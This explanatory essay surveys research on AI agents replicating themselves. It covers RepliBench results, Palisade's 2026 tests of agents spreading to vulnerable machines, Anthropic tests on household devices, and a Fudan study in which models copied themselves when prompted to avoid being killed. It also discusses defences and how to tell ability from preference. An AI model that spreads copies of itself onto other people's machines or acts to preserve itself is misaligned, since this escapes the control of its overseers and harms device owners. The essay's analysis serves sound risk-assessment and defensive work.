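An AI agent that tried to live this way would need a computer that could run a language model, and a way to get and keep it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center called an agent's abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems "autonomous replication and adaptation". They wanted to know whether an agent could do all of this in the outside world.

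The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, which separately tests whether an AI agent can obtain resources, make a working copy of itself and keep the copy running. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, citing TechCrunch, the models completed some individual tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings.

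Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to the new computers their copies would need.

An average score can hide a weakness of this kind. For example, an agent might obtain a computer in 10 percent of attempts, make a working copy in 90 percent, and keep the copy running in 10 percent. Its average score would be 37 percent. But it needs all three steps to succeed, so if the chances are independent, it would succeed overall in less than 1 percent of attempts.

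### The 2026 tests

The security research group Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 got a copy of themselves running on another computer in 81 percent of attempts, on a test network of deliberately vulnerable machines. A year earlier, the rate for Claude Opus 4 was 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

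In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process of self-replication in simplified tests on household devices. Saxton (2026) recounts in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, with an important protection missing.

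In many of these trials, the agent copied a different model from the one it ran on. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so Palisade had them install an open model called Qwen. A chain of copies that began with Opus would continue with Qwen, and neither version of Qwen that Palisade tested succeeded in more than 33 percent of attempts. When Qwen was the attacker, it copied its own weights, and its copies could repeat the process. In one run, it left copies in four countries.

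*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports a similar complaint from critics of the Anthropic tests, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. A device that depends on an outside model for copying is much like Spiegelman's RNA, which multiplied only while the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that they do not yet have a complete rogue replicator. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect these models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026. This extrapolation applies to performance in the simplified tests, and real devices could take longer.

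Palisade also built a simulator that chains copies together at the speeds and success rates from its tests. In the simulator, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the population doubles about every 53 minutes. The rented copies in the example above take over a thousand times as long to double because they have to earn the money for each new host, while the simulated copies have an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. After one more day at the same rate, there would be about two trillion copies, far more than the world's computers could run. Palisade presents the scenario as an upper limit.

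### Weak targets and large files

People who doubt that agents could spread like this outside a test mostly point out that the tests were easy. The researchers gave the agents suitable tools, told them to replicate, and pointed them at computers with known kinds of weakness. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes comments in The Guardian by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who considers the work valuable but expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

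A short calculation shows how much defences could matter. Suppose each copy makes n attempts to spread before someone finds and removes it, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. The population grows only if

p·n > 1

At Palisade's 81 percent success rate, the number of copies grows if each copy makes two attempts to replicate. At 33 percent, each copy needs four attempts. If ordinary defences lowered the rate to 1 percent, each would need more than 100, and any failed attempt might reveal it. Defenders can therefore stop the growth by blocking more attempts or finding copies sooner, even if they do neither perfectly.

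The size of a model also makes its copies easier to find. One model's weights in the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Moving them would take only about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but O'Reilly thinks that transferring that much data to every new host would be very conspicuous on a monitored network.

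This objection is weaker for small models. A common compression method stores each parameter in half a byte, so a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Zhou and Freeman report that such a model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. But smaller models are usually less reliable. Saxton ran one with a billion parameters on his home computer and gave it permission to control three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

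Cheap hardware also limits what copies can do once they are running. According to Saxton, the Anthropic team linked 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters on them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If launching a copy took 100,000 tokens of planning and trial and error, the boxes would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

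Such a group could hardly pay for its own hardware. If customers paid a dollar per million tokens, it would earn about three cents a day and need 67 years to recover the price of the boxes, even with free electricity. A population on hardware like this could therefore grow only by using machines that other people had bought. The number of poorly protected devices would then set its carrying capacity, which owners could lower by securing them.

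### Who pays for the host

An agent that rents its computers legally needs a way to pay and, in some cases, proof of identity. Researchers whom Albeu cites regard both as serious obstacles. Payment is not always an obstacle, since EternalSeedBox was built for a hosting company that accepts Bitcoin and takes orders from software, but EternalSeedBox lacks customers. Hosting a copy of a large language model would also cost more than hosting a video server. If a suitable machine rented for a dollar an hour, the agent would have to earn about $720 a month before it could save anything towards a copy.

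According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. Inside an AI company, an agent would not have to earn rent or find large hardware, because the machines are already there and somebody else pays for them. It would be limited by how much computing it could use before the company noticed. Engineers have so far contained runaway agents by switching off the models, but this might not be enough if copies were running on several systems.

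Criminals could also supply the money and the instructions. Jeff Watkins, an AI specialist interviewed by Live Science, considers this a more realistic near-term danger than a large model roaming the internet by itself. He expects attackers to use agents to speed up familiar kinds of crime. The attacker would then choose how much to copy, like the owner with a deadline, and pay for copies only while they bring in more than they cost.

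### Ability is not preference

An agent's ability to copy itself is not evidence that it prefers copying to its task. In Palisade's tests, copying was the task, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that the experiment measured the ability, not the propensity, to self-replicate. By the time of its report, AISI had found no evidence that models were trying to replicate spontaneously.

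Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 models prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", and 11 of them copied themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). A prompt like this sets survival as the goal without mentioning copies, so the models seem to have chosen copying as a means. That is a reason to be careful about giving agents such goals. But the researchers supplied the goal, and the result does not show what the models would do during ordinary tasks such as answering a customer's email.

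To test whether an agent prefers to copy itself, researchers could give it an ordinary task and a budget that it may use for either the task or copies, without suggesting that it copy itself or stay running. Some copying would prove little, because an agent that has plenty of time and can add hosts may finish more of its task by copying first. Copying would be stronger evidence of a preference if it continued after the point when a new copy could no longer make up for the resources used to create it, or if the agent gave up part of the task to make copies.
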